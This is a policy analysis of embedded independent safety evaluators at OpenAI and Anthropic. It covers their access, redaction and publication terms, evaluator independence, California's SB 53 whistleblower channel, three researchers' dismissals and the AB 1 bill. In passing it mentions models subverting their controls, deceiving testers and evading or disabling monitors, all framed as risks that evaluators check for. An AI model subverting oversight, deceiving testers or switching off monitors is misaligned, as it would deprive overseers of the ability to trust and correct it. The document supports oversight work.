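Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports.

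METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions. Transluce's staff can read selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents and the models' raw reasoning, but Transluce does not consider this comparable to an employee's access. Its staff can request more, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

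Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they compute. It will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, although Goodfire's findings could still be valuable.

Researchers quickly compared these terms with Altman's September statement, and many told NPR that the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the restrictions may loosen.

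### Who inside the company controls the evaluators

The table compares the two arrangements. The companies' published terms mostly do not assign these decisions to particular departments, so the last column is an estimate based on who would have the necessary knowledge.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors | Who would probably decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | What each assessment needs; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Research and security staff |
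| Scope | Risks, incidents and safeguards across the company | One main subject for each assessor | Safety leaders |
| Redaction | Set categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential or other non-public information, at OpenAI's request | Lawyers, with advice from safety and security staff |
| Delay | No right to delay in the accounts cited here | OpenAI can request time before publication | Security staff, who know how long a repair takes |
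| Right to publish | No veto | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Lawyers review; executives handle disputes |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is a sensible reason for delay in some cases. If an assessor finds a way to switch off a monitor, publishing it before it is fixed would help attackers and misbehaving models. Delay makes less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, because no software repair would make that safer to publish.

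Lawyers can recognize confidential information, but they need a safety researcher to tell them whether a conclusion still makes sense after a redaction. It would be unwise to leave that judgment to the researcher whose monitoring system the evaluator has just criticized. At Larkfield, the general counsel could decide on redactions and the vice president for safety could advise. The compliance team would log every deletion, and the evaluator could take disagreements to the board's risk committee.

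OpenAI already has something like this last step. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If Transluce found that an internal-only model deceives its testers, it could not publish the result, but Zico Kolter's committee, which can halt a release, would know. The agreement therefore helps the board more than it helps the public, and it makes the committee less dependent on managers for information.

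Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes Apollo's terms. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a whole weekend, for example, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

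The rule is defensible because an engineer can misremember, and no company wants a casual remark published as a finding. But employees usually know about problems before anyone writes them down. If the company also controls the logs, a true statement could remain unpublishable for months.

### Independence, money and personal ties

Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is hard to meet because nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked for or alongside the people who build them.

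In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

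METR's record is the best evidence against the charge of bias. It has published several criticisms of Anthropic's reports, and the company has publicly accepted some of them. The objection that METR lacks authority is much stronger. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for a government, and a bank cannot dismiss them. METR works at Anthropic under a contract, and Anthropic gave it access voluntarily. If METR lost that access, it could still publish a complaint, which would embarrass Anthropic but would not let METR see anything more.

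Funding for outside evaluators varies. In 2025 OpenAI offered all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, regardless of their results, and some declined. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. Anthropic plans to try part of its arrangement with nonprofit evaluators, including METR, with the evaluators funding their own work. It pays the consulting company Accenture directly for evaluation work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to 春夏冬.

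METR lacks the staff to work at many developers at once. Accenture may have enough, but it is also a large business with a partnership to protect, and a billion-dollar joint program hardly fits Anthropic's own definition of independence. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem and would prefer a fund with several contributors, or government money, but neither exists yet. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support resident evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

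Access also creates a security risk, as it would with internal auditors. Anthropic limits the risk by keeping the METR team small and isolated, and OpenAI reviews the Transluce staff before they arrive. But a company that may reject individuals for a conflict of interest could also reject its most persistent critic. Publishing the number of rejected candidates, with a general reason for each, would make this harder to hide.

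Good access does not guarantee good assessments. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has said that reviewers need expertise in the system they examine and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. A model can also perform very differently depending on the software around it, so testing it on its own may understate the risk. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers can at least compare how much access each was given.

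### California's channel for employees

Employees may know about problems that evaluators have not thought to ask about. They can use SB 53's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Its quarterly briefings to officers and directors must cover these responses as well as the reports. Monthly updates to an anonymous person require some kind of mailbox that both sides can use. Compliance staff would be a natural choice to run it, rather than research managers, since many reports will concern the managers' own projects.

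If an employee reports a danger the day after a briefing, the directors might not hear of it for about 90 days. The law allows the company to send them urgent reports immediately, which would avoid that delay.

SB 53 protects employees who report such concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Developers may not retaliate or use contracts to prevent these reports. The protection is valuable because something can be very dangerous without being illegal, and older whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct.

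The main criticism is that the law covers too few people. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In the invented case of the logging script, the safety researcher who repeated the task 40 times clearly qualifies. The engineer who first noticed the missing log maintains training software, so the company could argue that the job has nothing to do with such incidents.

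The narrow definition has some logic because it directs the channel toward people who can recognize a catastrophic risk and keeps out complaints about pay or ordinary bugs. But the definition of a reportable danger already excludes most such complaints. Opening the internal channel to all staff and contractors would burden a company very little, and SB 53 does not prevent it.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

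In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case has raised questions about how freely employees can talk to evaluators.

OpenAI said the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by Koch. The company called this a breach of trust and said an investigation had found violations of its policies. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

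The researchers dispute this. In a joint letter, they wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts are quite different:

- Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.
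- Balesni said he had worked with executives and the board on a commitment among several companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. He said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.
- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, take the researchers' side but quote both accounts. Neither side has made enough information public to settle the matter. An outsider would need to know what information the researchers shared, what the evaluator's agreement allowed it to see, and who had the authority to approve an exception.

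Korbak's case depends most clearly on the last point. An evaluator's contact has to answer dozens of small questions, and a lawyer cannot approve each answer without halting the investigation. If METR asked why a monitor had missed an event, and the honest answer mentioned an unreleased model, a researcher could reasonably consider the answer necessary for the investigation, while a lawyer could reasonably consider it a disclosure that needed permission. OpenAI is entitled to have a procedure for such cases. But if its managers can decide afterwards that a contact said too much, the next contact will say less, and the evaluator may not notice. The three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

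SB 53 gives limited help to an employee who reports a danger to a private evaluator such as METR, because the law does not name private evaluators among its recipients. An employee who reports a serious danger to the attorney general therefore has clearer protection than one who tells an evaluator the company invited. Other employment laws may protect the three employees, depending on the facts.

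Anthropic tells staff to share by default and lists the exceptions, which would avoid some of these disputes because an employee mainly has to recognize customer data, legal advice or model architecture. OpenAI's November rules include procedures for employee discussions, attestation and disputes, which may be partly a response to the October case. But attestation controls what Apollo can publish, and an employee can't learn from it alone what is safe to say. A written rule that names who decides and requires an answer within a day would help both the company and the contact.

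### A bill to make resident evaluators compulsory

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The bill would rewrite SB 53 and rename it the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is sponsoring this stronger version of it.

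In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the bill as SB 53 with resident evaluators, real enforcement and generally tougher rules. The bill would treat AI that recursively improves itself as a catastrophic risk. It would also lower the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which would cover many more models. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and expects legislators to fix some technical problems.

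AB 1 would address Gyges's best objection, because a company could no longer end outside scrutiny just by letting a contract expire. It would also increase demand for people who can do the work. METR already has a team at Anthropic and assessments planned at OpenAI, and a few nonprofits probably could not supply evaluators to every covered developer without hiring from those same companies.

Unless legislators pass AB 1 as an urgency measure, it is very unlikely to take effect before January 2028, about when the Illinois audits begin. Congress could act first, and the FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations such as compulsory resident evaluators. If federal law instead set only a minimum standard (floor preemption), California could probably keep them.
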